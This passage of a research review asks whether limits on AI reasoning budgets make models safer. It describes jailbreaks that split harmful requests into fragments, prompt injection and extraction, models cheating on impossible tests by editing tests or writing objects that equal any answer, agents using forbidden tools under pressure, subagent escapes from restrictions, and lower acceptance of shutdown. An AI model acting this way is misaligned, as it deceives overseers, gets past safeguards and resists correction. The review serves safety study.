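| High | 3,884 | 76% | 13.0% | 10.0% |

At low effort, the model wrote only a few sentences of reasoning. In nearly three quarters of cases, it assembled the fragments and answered without recognising that the result was harmful. About a page of reasoning prevented most of these failures. The larger GPT-oss-120b showed the same pattern. Between low and high effort, its share of safe responses rose from 72% to 92% with no surrounding text, and from 12% to 63% with 64,000 tokens of text.

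Fu and colleagues checked whether the models were failing to understand the fragments. They gave GPT-oss-20b harmless tasks split up in the same way, and it put them together correctly in 95% to 100% of cases, even in the longest texts. It also responded safely at least 99% of the time when the harmful request appeared whole in a long text. The model had difficulty when it had to do both at once. Fu and colleagues suggest that a model limited to a few sentences of reasoning may use them all to work out the aim of the request and have none left to judge it. Their reading of the models' reasoning supports this but doesn't prove it, because high effort may also have changed the models in other ways.

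These results make it hard to recommend a low budget as a protection against harmful requests. It can work when the request is plain, but good models need the least help with plain requests. Fu and colleagues found that, averaged across 15 models, at least 95% of responses were safe when the request appeared whole. Under a low budget, somebody with bad intentions could get around the refusals by splitting the request up. The budget would also make the answers less useful to that person by limiting the model's dangerous skills, but it wouldn't make the model any better at refusing.

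### Resisting manipulation

Many models also read web pages, emails and other material from people who are not their users. In a prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in this material, hoping the model will obey them. In a prompt extraction, somebody tries to get the model to reveal confidential instructions or passwords that its developer has given it. To resist either attack, the model must keep track of who wrote what and whose instructions it should follow.

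In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested whether more thinking helps models resist attacks. They gave o1-preview and o1-mini simple calculations along with a block of text to ignore, which contained an attack meant to make them give a particular wrong answer. Longer attacks worked better, but for an attack of any fixed length, the success rate fell towards zero as the models thought more. The same usually happened when the attack was in a web page that the model had to consult. The researchers had not trained the models against these attacks, and they increased the models' thinking the same way OpenAI does to improve ordinary performance.

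In another experiment, 40 people tried to get o1-preview to break its content rules at five levels of thinking, without knowing which level they faced. The average number of attempts they needed rose from 11.0 at the lowest level to about 16 at each of the three middle levels and 22.6 at the highest. Attacks that had succeeded at one level were then tried at the others, and worked 36% of the time against the lowest level and 19% against the highest.

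Zaremba and colleagues found important exceptions. In one, more thinking did little against a program that kept rewording harmful requests until they seemed innocent. For example, it might turn a request for help hiding wrongdoing into a general question about privacy. The program succeeded within a few attempts at every level of thinking. The researchers blame the rules more than the model, because the reworded requests often no longer clearly broke them. More thinking can help a model apply a rule, but it can't resolve cases where the rule is unclear.

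Another exception is a rare case in which weakness protected a model from attack. An attack that told the model to multiply the correct answer by seven failed when the model did very little thinking, apparently because it couldn't carry out the instruction. With somewhat more thinking, the attack succeeded more often, and with a lot more it stopped working. For such attacks, a moderate thinking budget is worse than either extreme because the model has enough time to follow the instruction but not enough to identify it as one it shouldn't follow.

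Wu and colleagues found similar benefits in smaller open models. As the budget grew from 100 to 16,000 tokens, the share of planted instructions that QwQ-32B ignored rose from about 35% to about 75%, and its success in protecting secrets rose from about 60% to about 80%. In both tests, the prompt contained an explicit rule, such as an instruction not to follow any commands in the supplied document. Wu and colleagues think longer reasoning helped because it gave the models a better chance to notice and apply this rule. Harmful requests are more ambiguous, which may be why extra thinking didn't help with those.

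As with harmful requests, the benefit disappeared when the researchers examined the reasoning itself. In the prompt injection test, R1-Qwen-14B's reasoning was free of malicious content about 90% of the time at 100 tokens, but less than 20% of the time at 16,000. In the test with secrets, the model's score fell by about 60 percentage points. How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants. A planted instruction in the reasoning does little damage if the model ends up ignoring it, but a password that appears there has leaked to anyone who can read the reasoning.

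Hiding the reasoning doesn't fully solve the problem either. Some models search the web or run programs while they think, so an attack could cause damage before the final answer. Attackers have also found ways to get models to reveal hidden reasoning. A developer who wants the protection of long reasoning therefore has to guard both its text and the actions the model takes during it.

How much protection longer thinking adds also depends on the model's training. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra thinking helps more when an attack resembles the model's training data, and finds that it helps most in models that are already robust. This could explain why longer thinking helped OpenAI's models so much, and why Balaji and colleagues' models, after safety training, became safer as their reasoning got longer. It also means that a tight thinking budget may reduce robustness most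 in the models whose developers have done most to protect them.

An attacker may try to weaken a model's defenses by shortening its thinking. Zaremba and colleagues tested a prompt that does this, and it made o1-mini much easier to manipulate but had less effect on o1-preview. They suggest treating unusually short reasoning as a possible sign of an attack. A developer who sets a low thinking budget gives every attacker this advantage, even those who don't try to shorten the model's thinking.

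Unusually long reasoning can also be a warning sign. At all but the lowest effort level, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases where the model thought longest than in cases of typical length. Zaremba and colleagues describe models caught in unproductive loops of thought, and warn that attackers could cause such loops. A cap set well above the usual length would be a reasonable precaution against manipulation, because it might stop some of these runs without affecting ordinary reasoning. But a cap low enough to shorten most of the model's reasoning would probably make the model easier to manipulate.

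### The model's own misconduct

Longer thinking might also make a model more likely to cause harm that nobody asked for. The clearest sign of this comes from Gema and colleagues, who asked models about being switched off. As Claude Sonnet 4's reasoning grew longer, the share of its answers that accepted being switched off fell from 60% to 47%. The share rose slightly for OpenAI's o3, from 72% to 76%, and stayed at 71% to 72% for DeepSeek's R1.

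Without thinking, Sonnet 4 tended to answer that it had no sense of self-preservation. With a thinking budget of 16,384 tokens, it often wrote about a reluctance to stop helping people, and usually questioned whether this feeling was real or only simulated. The denials don't show that the model had a safer disposition, even if they may sound safer, because they could be stock replies that training has made easy to give. If so, a low budget would hide the model's reluctance without removing it, which would make the model harder to assess.

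One trend like this is also weak evidence. Gema and colleagues ran 15 sets of safety questions on several models, and most results were flat or too noisy to interpret. They chose to examine the questions about being switched off because the trend there was clear, but with so many comparisons, a few clear trends could arise by chance. On questions about whether a model would accept correction, several models gave worse answers once they were allowed to think, but thinking for longer made little further difference. The refusals in *SafeChain* also depended more on whether a model thought than on how long it thought. All of these questions measure what a model says it would do, which may differ from what it does when it has a task.

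Longer thinking can also lead models to make simple mistakes. In one test, Gema and colleagues told models that they had two items, such as an apple and an orange, added irrelevant mathematical puzzles, and asked how many items there were. Claude Opus 4 was right almost every time without thinking, but only 85% to 90% of the time after long reasoning. When questions contained five such distractions, R1's shortest answers were right about 70% of the time and its longest about 30%. The models often considered the simple answer, then returned to the irrelevant details and got it wrong. Longer reasoning did not cause a similar drop in accuracy on standard arithmetic tests, which lack these distractions.

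To judge how dangerous such failures are, it helps to know whether a model fails in the same way every time. A model that consistently pursues the wrong goal is more worrying than one that makes scattered mistakes. Hägele and colleagues measured this by giving models the same question at least 30 times and splitting the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is the error from its answers differing between attempts. The paper defines incoherence as the variance divided by the total error. Suppose a model writes a program that must pass several tests. If it always fails the same half of them, its total error is 0.5, all from bias, so its incoherence is 0. If it passes each test half the time at random, the total error is still 0.5, but bias² and variance are each 0.25, so its incoherence is 0.5. If it passes each test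 90% of the time, the total error falls to 0.1, of which 0.09 is variance, so its incoherence rises to 0.9. High incoherence therefore means that a model's failures have little in common, whether or not it fails often.

Hägele and colleagues tested Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science questions, programming tasks and safety questions. Incoherence rose with the length of reasoning and the number of actions. This was partly because hard questions lead to longer reasoning, but the pattern remained among answers to the same question, where those longer than the median were much more incoherent than shorter ones, although about equally accurate. However, asking the models to reason for longer slightly reduced incoherence in all of them except Sonnet 4. Long reasoning that arises on its own is thus a sign of erratic behaviour, but a larger reasoning budget doesn't seem to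 cause that behaviour.

A tight budget is therefore a poor remedy for erratic behaviour. The longer answers were about as accurate as the shorter ones, so discarding them would barely change overall accuracy. Averaging several answers worked better. In one test with o4-mini, the variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged, and the bias stayed the same. But averaging takes more computation, and it is seldom possible when a model acts in the world, because the model can't undo its first attempt and try again.

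Hägele and colleagues conclude that the failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal. But they chose tasks with clear right answers, where training had probably rewarded the right thing. When training rewards the wrong thing, they expect consistent errors to dominate as models improve. Examples of such errors include choosing the drug that relieves pain for twelve weeks and then ruins the liver, and much cheating on tests. Their results therefore don't show that longer reasoning is safe when a system pursues a flawed proxy.

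All the models whose thinking these researchers varied are more than a year old and much weaker than the best models of late 2026. Gema and colleagues recommend testing safety across the full range of reasoning lengths, because a model that behaves well after a short deliberation may behave differently after a long one. Companies already make such comparisons for performance. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that Fable 5 did best on Vending-Bench, a test of running a simulated business, at "high" effort rather than "max". Comparing safety across effort settings is just as important. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that, in tests as a coding and computer-use agent without its usual extra safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than the other models tested. A customer choosing an effort setting would also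 need to know whether the same model refuses less often at low effort than at high.

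## What if the harmful solution is the easiest to find?

Some tasks reverse the assumption behind a time limit. Suppose the company wants a painkiller much stronger than any on the market. Perhaps one design in ten thousand achieves this safely, while one in ten is a strong opioid that does very well in a twelve-week trial and leaves many patients addicted. In the search model, this exchanges the two probabilities. The chance h that a single draw is harmful becomes 0.1, and the chance s that it is acceptable becomes 0.0001. If the score still ranks harmful answers highest, best-of-n gives these results:

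| Draws | Harmful answer | Acceptable answer | Nothing usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.01% | 90% |
| 10 | 65% | 0.04% | 35% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 0.003% | 0.5% |

No number of draws makes this system useful, let alone safe. Its success rate peaks at about 0.04%, at around ten draws, when it already returns an opioid about two-thirds of the time. The other selection rules fail too. A system that stops at the first design to pass the trial returns an opioid 99.9% of the time, and a quantilizer that picks from the top 10% of designs returns only opioids.

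More time can even make the system safer. Suppose the company improves the score so that the safe molecule ranks above the opioids, though opioids still pass. After 50 draws, the system has usually found only opioids, so it returns one 99% of the time. It returns the safe molecule 63% of the time after 10,000 draws, and more than 99% of the time after 50,000. Capping this system at 50 draws as a precaution would therefore cause nearly all of the harm.

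The argument applies to any search, not only to random draws. A search takes some time to reach an acceptable solution and some time to reach a harmful one. If the time limit is shorter than both, the system returns nothing. If it is longer than both, the system finds both solutions and returns the one that scores higher. If it falls between the two, the system finds and returns only the easier solution. Such a limit is ideal when the acceptable solution is easier to find and the worst possible choice when the harmful one is, so the same system with the same limit can be safe on one task and dangerous on another.

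### Satisficing

Taylor and colleagues raised this problem in 2016 as an objection to satisficing, which means accepting any option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. Bostrom had suggested building AI systems that satisfice, though he had acknowledged this problem himself. Taylor and colleagues agreed that satisficing would work if a system found easy strategies before extreme ones, but they doubted that this would always happen. In their example, a clever system must make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with a 99.9% probability of success. The first plan it considers might be to make as many paperclips as physically possible. That plan may well meet the threshold, so the system would stop looking and carry it out.

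An extreme plan may come first because it is simple. A modest plan has to allow for broken machines, bad wire and miscounts, whereas making as many as possible covers all of these. A limit on deliberation restricts only the thinking, and the extreme plan takes very little thinking to find, even though carrying it out would take enormous resources. Lowering the threshold to 90% would let more of the modest plans qualify, but the extreme plan would still qualify.

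The easy solution can also be trivial. Taylor and colleagues imagine a system that learns what a screwdriver is from 10,000 examples and then has to make some. It might produce extremely tiny screwdrivers, which may be cheaper and easier to make and still fit the definition it has learned. Limiting the system's deliberation would not help here, because extra deliberation is not the cause of the problem.

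In another of their examples, a robot has to put a sandwich in a room, and it judges its success by a camera, a scale and a button that a person presses. It could deceive these sensors with a photograph of a sandwich and a rock of the right weight, or replace their signals with a virtual world. Taylor and colleagues see little reason for the robot to build a virtual world, since fetching a sandwich is probably easier. They expect this sort of deception to be more likely when the real task is very difficult.

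### The least powerful genie

*Summoning the Least Powerful Genie*, a 2015 post on the forum LessWrong, proposes making speed part of the system's goal. Its author says that weakening an AI is difficult in practice because nobody knows how much computing power a task needs or at what point a system becomes dangerous. One could raise the power in steps until the system succeeds, but the author prefers to penalise the system for the computing it uses, so that it has a reason to use no more than necessary.

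In the post's example, an AI must plan how to collect 10,080 paperclips. A second AI, with unlimited resources, only predicts how likely each plan is to succeed. The first AI's goal is to find a plan with a 90% chance of success as quickly as possible. It gains nothing from raising that chance to 99.99%, so it has no reason to make spare paperclips or build elaborate sensors to check the count. It also has no reason to improve its own code unless doing so saves more time than it takes. The author suggests further penalties for using memory and for producing long plans. The scheme requires a task that the system can pass or fail, so it can't handle a request for as many paperclips as possible.

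This goes further than satisficing, because a satisficer has no particular reason to settle early. A year later, Taylor and colleagues suggested research on a similar penalty that would discourage displays of high intelligence and lead a system to achieve its goal quickly and with little waste.

Commenters on the post questioned whether faster plans are safer. One asked how we could know that the fastest plan is the safest, since the AI might generate unsafe plans faster than safe ones. Another asked why plans that need less computing should be safer, and pointed out that a system that expects simple plans to fail can go straight to complicated ones. The author replied that a less powerful intelligence could also have thought of these fast plans, and that humans aren't intelligent enough for us to worry about them taking over the world. For complicated plans, the author wanted the system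 to use as much computing as the task required, but no more. The author conceded that this approach doesn't guarantee safety, but claimed that it significantly reduces the risk.

The reply works well against plans that require superhuman ingenuity, such as secretly building new technology to seize control. It does not help with harm that anyone could think of, and people have done great damage with opioids without help from a superintelligence. In the case of the stronger painkiller, if the score ranks the safe molecule first, the proposal is worse than having no limit. A system that maximizes the score would keep searching until it found that molecule, but one designed to finish quickly would return the opioid.

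The author was more worried about another easy answer. The AI might simply output a slightly modified copy of its own source code, without the time penalty, and leave the task to the copy. A commenter recognised this as the subagent problem, in which a restricted system gets around its restrictions by creating an unrestricted one. The author had several answers:

- Designing another AI should usually be harder than solving the task, so a system in a hurry would not do it.
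- Developers may be able to keep the system from seeing its own source code, just as humans can't see theirs.
- The plan would also have to obtain a computer for the copy and make the copy care about paperclips.
- A penalty on long plans would rule out including a long program.

These answers rely on the assumption that another AI is difficult to obtain. That was reasonable in 2015, but an agent with internet access can now pass a task to another language model in a few lines of code. For a hard task, doing so could easily be the shortest plan, and keeping the agent's own source code secret would not prevent it.

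Commenters also feared that the predictor, a powerful system built to predict accurately, might seize more computers to improve its predictions. The author answered that a predictor is not an agent, because it has no goals and outputs only a number. The author added that the scheme could drop the predictor and have the main AI estimate its own chance of success. But that would remove the only independent check, and an AI that can finish as soon as its own estimate reaches 90% has an incentive to overestimate.

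### Programming tasks with no honest solution

For language models, researchers can create the reversed case by making the honest route impossible. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests of ordinary programming tasks so that they contradicted the written description of the task. In one version they changed the expected result of a single test, and in the other they added a test that conflicted with an existing one. They told the models to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if the tests were flawed. A model can therefore pass only by breaking the instructions, so the ideal pass rate is zero.

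On 349 tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs in large software projects, GPT-5 cheated in 76% of cases when a single test was wrong and in 54% when two tests conflicted. On 103 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, which asks for single functions, it cheated in 2.9% of cases when a single test was wrong. The models had tools for editing files on SWE-bench but not on LiveCodeBench, which may explain some of the difference.

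Claude models mostly cheated in a simple way, by editing the tests, but some of the cheating was ingenious. GPT-5 once wrote an object defined as equal to any piece of text, so that it matched two contradictory answers. Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote a program that counted how often a test called it and changed its answer on the second call.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong and colleagues found that models cheated more often on the impossible version of a SWE-bench task when the original task was easier, the opposite of what they had expected. Their explanation is that even a cheating model has to understand the code first, which takes longer in a complicated project. Gui, by contrast, found that coding agents looked for existing answers mostly on the hardest problems. The two results are compatible if what matters is how hard cheating is compared with honest work. In Gui's study, a harder bug made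 honest work harder but did not make an existing fix much harder to find. In *ImpossibleBench*, honest work could never pass, so a harder task only made cheating harder.

One comparison in the study resembles a time limit. On average, models cheated on 33% of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks when they had a single submission and 38% when they could submit again after a failure. Limiting a model to one submission would have prevented only about an eighth of the cheating. It also reduced honest success on the original tasks from 83% to 80%. Models could still do many rounds of work before submitting, so this limited their feedback more than their thinking.

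Other changes made a much greater difference:

| Change | Effect on cheating |
|---|---|
| Letting the model stop and ask for a human | GPT-5 fell from 54% to 9%, o3 from 49% to 12%, and Claude Opus 4.1 much less |
| Telling the model to stop if the tests are flawed, instead of to pass all of them | GPT-5 fell from 92% to 1% on conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks |
| Hiding the tests | Cheating fell almost to zero, but honest performance also fell |
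| Making the tests read-only | Prevented edits to the tests but not other tricks |

The first two changes gave the models an acceptable way to fail, and the last two made the shortcut harder to reach. Instructions don't always work this well. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, the stricter wording only reduced GPT-5's cheating from 66% to 54%.

### Time pressure or repeated failure?

Models cheated frequently in *ImpossibleBench* without any time pressure. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether pressure adds to the problem. Its 979 scenarios covered cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and AI systems that copy or spread themselves. Each scenario gave an agent a task and two tools that could complete it. The safe tool required the agent to collect some information first. The harmful tool required no input, but the instructions forbade it and described the damage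 it would do. One harmful tool gained access to system logs by forcibly raising the agent's own privileges.

Every correct attempt to use the safe tool returned an error, with a note saying the agent had not caused it. The agent then received up to twelve increasingly urgent messages from increasingly senior people. Sehwag and colleagues ran each scenario with six kinds of pressure, including financial losses, shrinking resources, threats to replace the agent, and deadlines that moved from more than six months away to less than an hour. A run ended when the agent used the harmful tool or the messages ran out.

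Across twelve models, agents chose the harmful tool in 18.6% of scenarios before any pressure and in 46.9% by the end. The rate rose from 2.2% to 10.5% for OpenAI's o3 and from 3.7% to 77.8% for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. When asked directly, the models correctly answered in more than 99% of cases that they were not allowed to use the harmful tool.

These figures don't isolate the effect of pressure. A full run gives the agent 13 chances to choose the harmful tool, and one harmful choice is enough for the run to count as harmful. If the risk in every round had been 18.6%, the first-round average, about 93% of runs would have ended in harm. Repetition alone could therefore explain the rise in the average. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, though, a 3.7% risk in each of 13 rounds would have led to harm in only about 39% of runs, so something about the later rounds must have made the harmful choice more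 likely. The cause could have been the messages or the growing number of failures, since the two increased together.

Some evidence suggests that the pressure messages mattered. More than 90% of GPT-4o's harmful calls came immediately after one, and many models mentioned the pressure when justifying their choice. But a neutral reminder that the job was unfinished might have had the same effect, and only a comparison with such reminders could settle this. Deadlines were not especially powerful compared with the other five kinds of pressure. Agents chose the harmful tool in 46.4% of scenarios under time pressure and in 42.8% to 49.0% under the other kinds. On average, about 35% of a model's harmful choices came before any pressure message, and another 23% came after the first and mildest one.

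Anthropic looked for a cause inside Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (Anthropic, 2026) describes experiments in which the model wrote short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions. In the full paper of the same title, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) explain that they averaged the model's internal activity over the stories for one emotion and subtracted the average over all emotions. This left a pattern, or vector, typical of that emotion. They stress that such patterns don't imply that the model feels anything.

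In one coding task, the model had to write a function that added up a list of numbers within an impossibly short running time. Its first solution was correct but too slow, and the "desperate" pattern grew stronger as its attempts failed. The model then found that all the test lists shared a mathematical property, which allowed a fast shortcut that would give wrong answers for other lists. The pattern peaked when the model considered cheating this way and faded once the shortcut passed the tests. The researchers then artificially strengthened or weakened such patterns across similar impossible tasks. Strengthening "desperate" increased cheating and strengthening "calm" reduced it, so the patterns influence the behaviour.

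The deadline in this task limited the program's running time, not the model's thinking time, so the experiment is mainly about repeated failure. But Anthropic also observed the "desperate" pattern during a long coding session, when the model noticed that it was using up its token budget. A budget that the model can see might therefore encourage shortcuts even without repeated failure, but nobody varied the budget in these experiments to test this. Reading the model's reasoning might not reveal the problem, because artificially strengthening the "desperate" pattern sometimes made the model cheat while its reasoning stayed calm and methodical.

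The evidence therefore suggests that models take shortcuts more because honest attempts fail than because time is short. *ImpossibleBench* produced high rates of cheating without any deadline, and in *PropensityBench* deadlines had about as much effect as promises of power. However, none of these studies gave a model less time to think. *PropensityBench* only told its agents that time was short, and every agent got the same number of turns per round. The studies show that models take easy shortcuts when honest work fails, but not whether a smaller reasoning budget would make this more or less common.

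### Which tasks suit a time limit?

Tasks fall into three main types, according to how hard it is to find the honest solution and the harmful one:

| Honest solution | Harmful solution | Example | Likely result of a short limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Hard | A slightly better version of a known painkiller | A modest, usable answer |
| Hard | Easy | A much stronger painkiller, or a program that must pass contradictory tests | The shortcut |
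| Hard | Hard | A cure for Parkinson's disease, judged by patients' health over ten years | Nothing usable |

When both solutions are hard to find, a short limit is harmless, but the system is unlikely to solve the task. Whether a long limit is safe depends on the ratio between the two probabilities. If s is 0.0001 and h is a thousand times smaller, 50,000 draws give about 99% success and 0.5% harm, the same odds as 50 draws on the easy painkiller task. If both are 0.0001, the chance of success never exceeds 25%, and when it reaches 25%, the chance of harm is 50%. A few trials can't measure this ratio in advance, because they would find neither solution.

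Researchers can also mislead themselves by testing only one type of task. Taylor and colleagues suggested testing mild optimisation in video games with glitches that a player can exploit only through a particularly clever sequence of actions. The harmful solution in these games is hard to find by design, so a limit that works there could still fail on a task where the harmful solution is easy to find.

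A developer can often guess the type of task by looking for the easiest way to earn a high score. In the drug trial, anyone who knows about opioids will see the problem immediately. It also helps to check whether experts have already tried the task and failed. If chemists have spent decades failing to make a stronger, safe painkiller, a system that seems to find one in an hour has more likely found a flaw in the trial.

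The developer can test this more directly by sampling answers without selecting among them and having experts examine each one. If one answer in ten is harmful, 30 draws will include at least one harmful answer 96% of the time. Showing that harmful answers are rare takes far more draws. If N draws contain no harmful answer, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence only that h is below about 3/N, so showing that h is below 0.0001 would take about 30,000 clean draws. The experts also have to recognise the harm. They would spot an opioid but might miss a new compound that ruins the liver in the second year.

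Developers can also use Zhong and colleagues' method to test agents that work through many steps. They make a version of the task with no honest solution and measure how often, and how quickly, the agent still passes. A high pass rate means that the shortcut is easy to find. The result applies only to that agent with those instructions and tools, since a change in the wording of the instructions was enough to cut GPT-5's pass rate from 92% to 1%.

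An agent may also start honestly and turn to a harmful shortcut later. In *PropensityBench*, agents that used the harmful tool had first tried the safe one about three times on average. A limit on failed attempts could prevent some of the harm from such agents, even when the shortcut is easy, by ending the run before they turn to it. The limit would help less with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which tried the safe tool only about 1.5 times before giving up on it.

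## How much dangerous ability does a time limit remove?

A time limit protects people from a hard-to-find harmful plan only if the system can't find the plan before time runs out. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom considered a strict limit under which an Oracle AI would have to answer by a deadline or return "undetermined", and would then switch off. They pointed out that nobody knows how fast such a system could do damage, and that a limit short enough to be certainly safe may be too short to be useful.

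Researchers can measure how well existing models perform dangerous tasks under different limits, though nobody can measure the safe interval for a superintelligence. The best measurements are of hacking, because testers can build their own target networks and easily tell whether an attack worked.

### Hacking skill at different budgets

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, keeps a private collection of hacking tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, describes runs of up to 50 million tokens, 10 to 50 times what testers usually allowed. The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. Raising the budget from 10 to 50 million tokens let the models solve about another 8% of the tasks.

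When ability grows with the logarithm of the budget, a limit is a weak tool, because the developer has to remove most of the budget to remove much of the ability. AISI describes a hypothetical model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. The larger budget is 25 times the smaller, or about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds a little over five percentage points. Halving the larger budget would lower the success rate only from 30% to about 25%. To bring it back to 5%, the developer would have to remove 96% of the tokens.

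Another measure of a model's ability is the length of the tasks it can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon as the task length at which an agent should succeed with a given reliability, where length is the time a human expert takes. METR estimates the horizon by fitting a curve to the agent's success rate on tasks of different lengths. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent with a one-hour limit may finish work that would take a person most of a day.

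AISI uses the horizon at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from July 2026, compares horizons on its hacking tasks at two budgets. Lyptus Research made a similar comparison with its own tasks, as The Decoder reported. The two organisations' figures are not directly comparable, but both show how much a larger budget adds:

| Model | Smaller budget | Larger budget |
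|---|---|---|
| A recent frontier model (AISI) | 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens | 4 hours with 50 million |
| AISI's estimate for the current frontier | 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens | 14 hours with 50 million |
| GPT-5.3 Codex (Lyptus) | 3.1 hours with 2 million tokens | 10.5 hours with 10 million |

In AISI's figures, giving models 20 times as many tokens made their time horizons six or seven times as long. Cutting the token budget to a twentieth would therefore still leave the strongest models able to do two-hour hacking tasks reliably.

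Limits work best against long tasks. For each of 78 hacking tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, AISI looked for the successful run that used the fewest tokens. It found that the tokens needed grew nearly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, though individual tasks varied a lot. A one-minute task took thousands of tokens and an hour-long task took millions, while a week's work would take billions. AISI's test "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a cap of 10 million would have stopped every model tested from finishing, though models could still have completed some of the steps.

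### What a model can do without deliberating

A limit on deliberation does little to abilities that a model has already acquired in training. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a network on ten million chess games in which Stockfish, a conventional chess program, had evaluated the possible moves. The network reached a blitz rating of 2,895 against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It picked its moves without looking ahead, so a limit on search depth would have had no effect. Stockfish had done the searching beforehand, and training on its evaluations gave the network something like intuition.

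Language models can also solve some problems without writing down any reasoning. In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, asked models for immediate answers to mathematics problems. Claude Opus 4.5 solved about half of the problems that would take a typical entrant in an American school mathematics competition three and a half minutes. The length of problem that models could solve at this rate had been doubling about every nine months. Opus 4.5 itself estimated the human times, so the trend may be more reliable than the figure. The same model can solve much longer problems with written reasoning, so preventing it from reasoning in writing still removes most of its mathematical ability, though the amount that remains is growing.

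Questions that depend mainly on knowledge may need hardly any deliberation. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a paper from AISI, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models on difficult medical conversations with up to 10 million tokens, and all six stopped improving within the first 16,000. The researchers caution that their testing method or automatic grader may have hidden later gains. If the same is true of dangerous questions in medicine or chemistry, only an extremely tight cap would affect them, and a harmful fact may take only a sentence to state.

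Some tasks have a minimum length, whatever the model's skill. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* notes that a model can't finish a software project in fewer tokens than the code contains, whereas it could in principle answer a numerical problem in a single token. A cap shorter than the shortest working program therefore prevents any model from writing the program in one run. A higher cap works only if the model needs to deliberate first, and a better model may need to deliberate less.

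### Stronger models under the same cap

AISI's tests show that a fixed cap gives less protection as models improve. To keep results comparable, AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task when it measures their time horizons. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the 80% horizon under this cap doubled every 4.7 months from late 2024 to February 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes. Claude Mythos Preview, released the following April, solved all six of the tasks that take experts eight hours or more every time. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time under the cap, and the sixth every time without it. The same cap therefore no longer stopped these models from solving almost all of the tasks in that set.

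These figures give a rough estimate of how long a cap stays effective. Cutting the budget from 50 million tokens to 2.5 million shortened the frontier horizon from 14 hours to 2, a factor of seven, or 2.8 doublings. At one doubling every 4.7 months, models make up that loss in about 13 months. To hold the horizon constant, a developer would have to cut the cap by a factor of about 15 each year, from 2.5 million tokens to roughly 160,000 in the first year. This assumes that the horizon depends on the budget in the same way at much smaller budgets, which nobody has shown, and that progress continues at the earlier rate. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well ahead of that rate.

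Stronger models can do more within a cap partly because they use it more efficiently. McFadyen and colleagues compared successive models on six sets of tasks and found that newer models used significantly fewer tokens on four of them, with the largest reduction on hacking tasks. However, most of the progress came from solving harder tasks and solving them more consistently. More training can also make up for less deliberation. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the computation needs about 25 times as much computation in use to perform equally well. If a developer cuts a model's deliberation 25-fold, the next model could therefore regain the lost ability with ten times the training computation.

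Newer models also gain more from large budgets, so a cap shortens their horizons by more hours. Among models from the past year, AISI found that the trend in horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The smaller budget shortens the estimated frontier horizon by 12 hours and that of the weaker model in the table by a little over three hours. But under the cap, the frontier models can still do tasks three times as long as the weaker model can, and that remaining ability determines how much harm is possible.

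It is also becoming harder to measure how much dangerous ability remains under a time limit. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported that METR's 50% horizon for software tasks had risen from about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The uncertainty range for the newer estimate was 5.3 to 66 hours. METR now warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that abilities useful for AI research were getting harder to measure.

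AISI has responded by building harder tests. Its hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its designers did not deliberately include a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run with their hacking safeguards disabled, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. A developer who had chosen a budget by testing GPT-5.6 Sol could have badly underestimated what its successors could do.

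### Many short runs instead of one long one

A limit on one run doesn't limit how many runs somebody starts. The chance of at least one success grows with repeated runs, as it does with repeated draws in best-of-n. In AISI's hypothetical example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens has a 30% chance of succeeding at least once in seven independent attempts. Those attempts use 14 million tokens in total, while a single run needs 50 million to reach the same success rate.

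But this calculation assumes that the model has a 5% chance at every task. If it instead always solves the same 5% of tasks and never solves the rest, repeated attempts would gain nothing. Real models fall in between. On tasks that take experts between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. Enough repeated attempts could therefore raise its success from about half of these tasks to at most about two-thirds.

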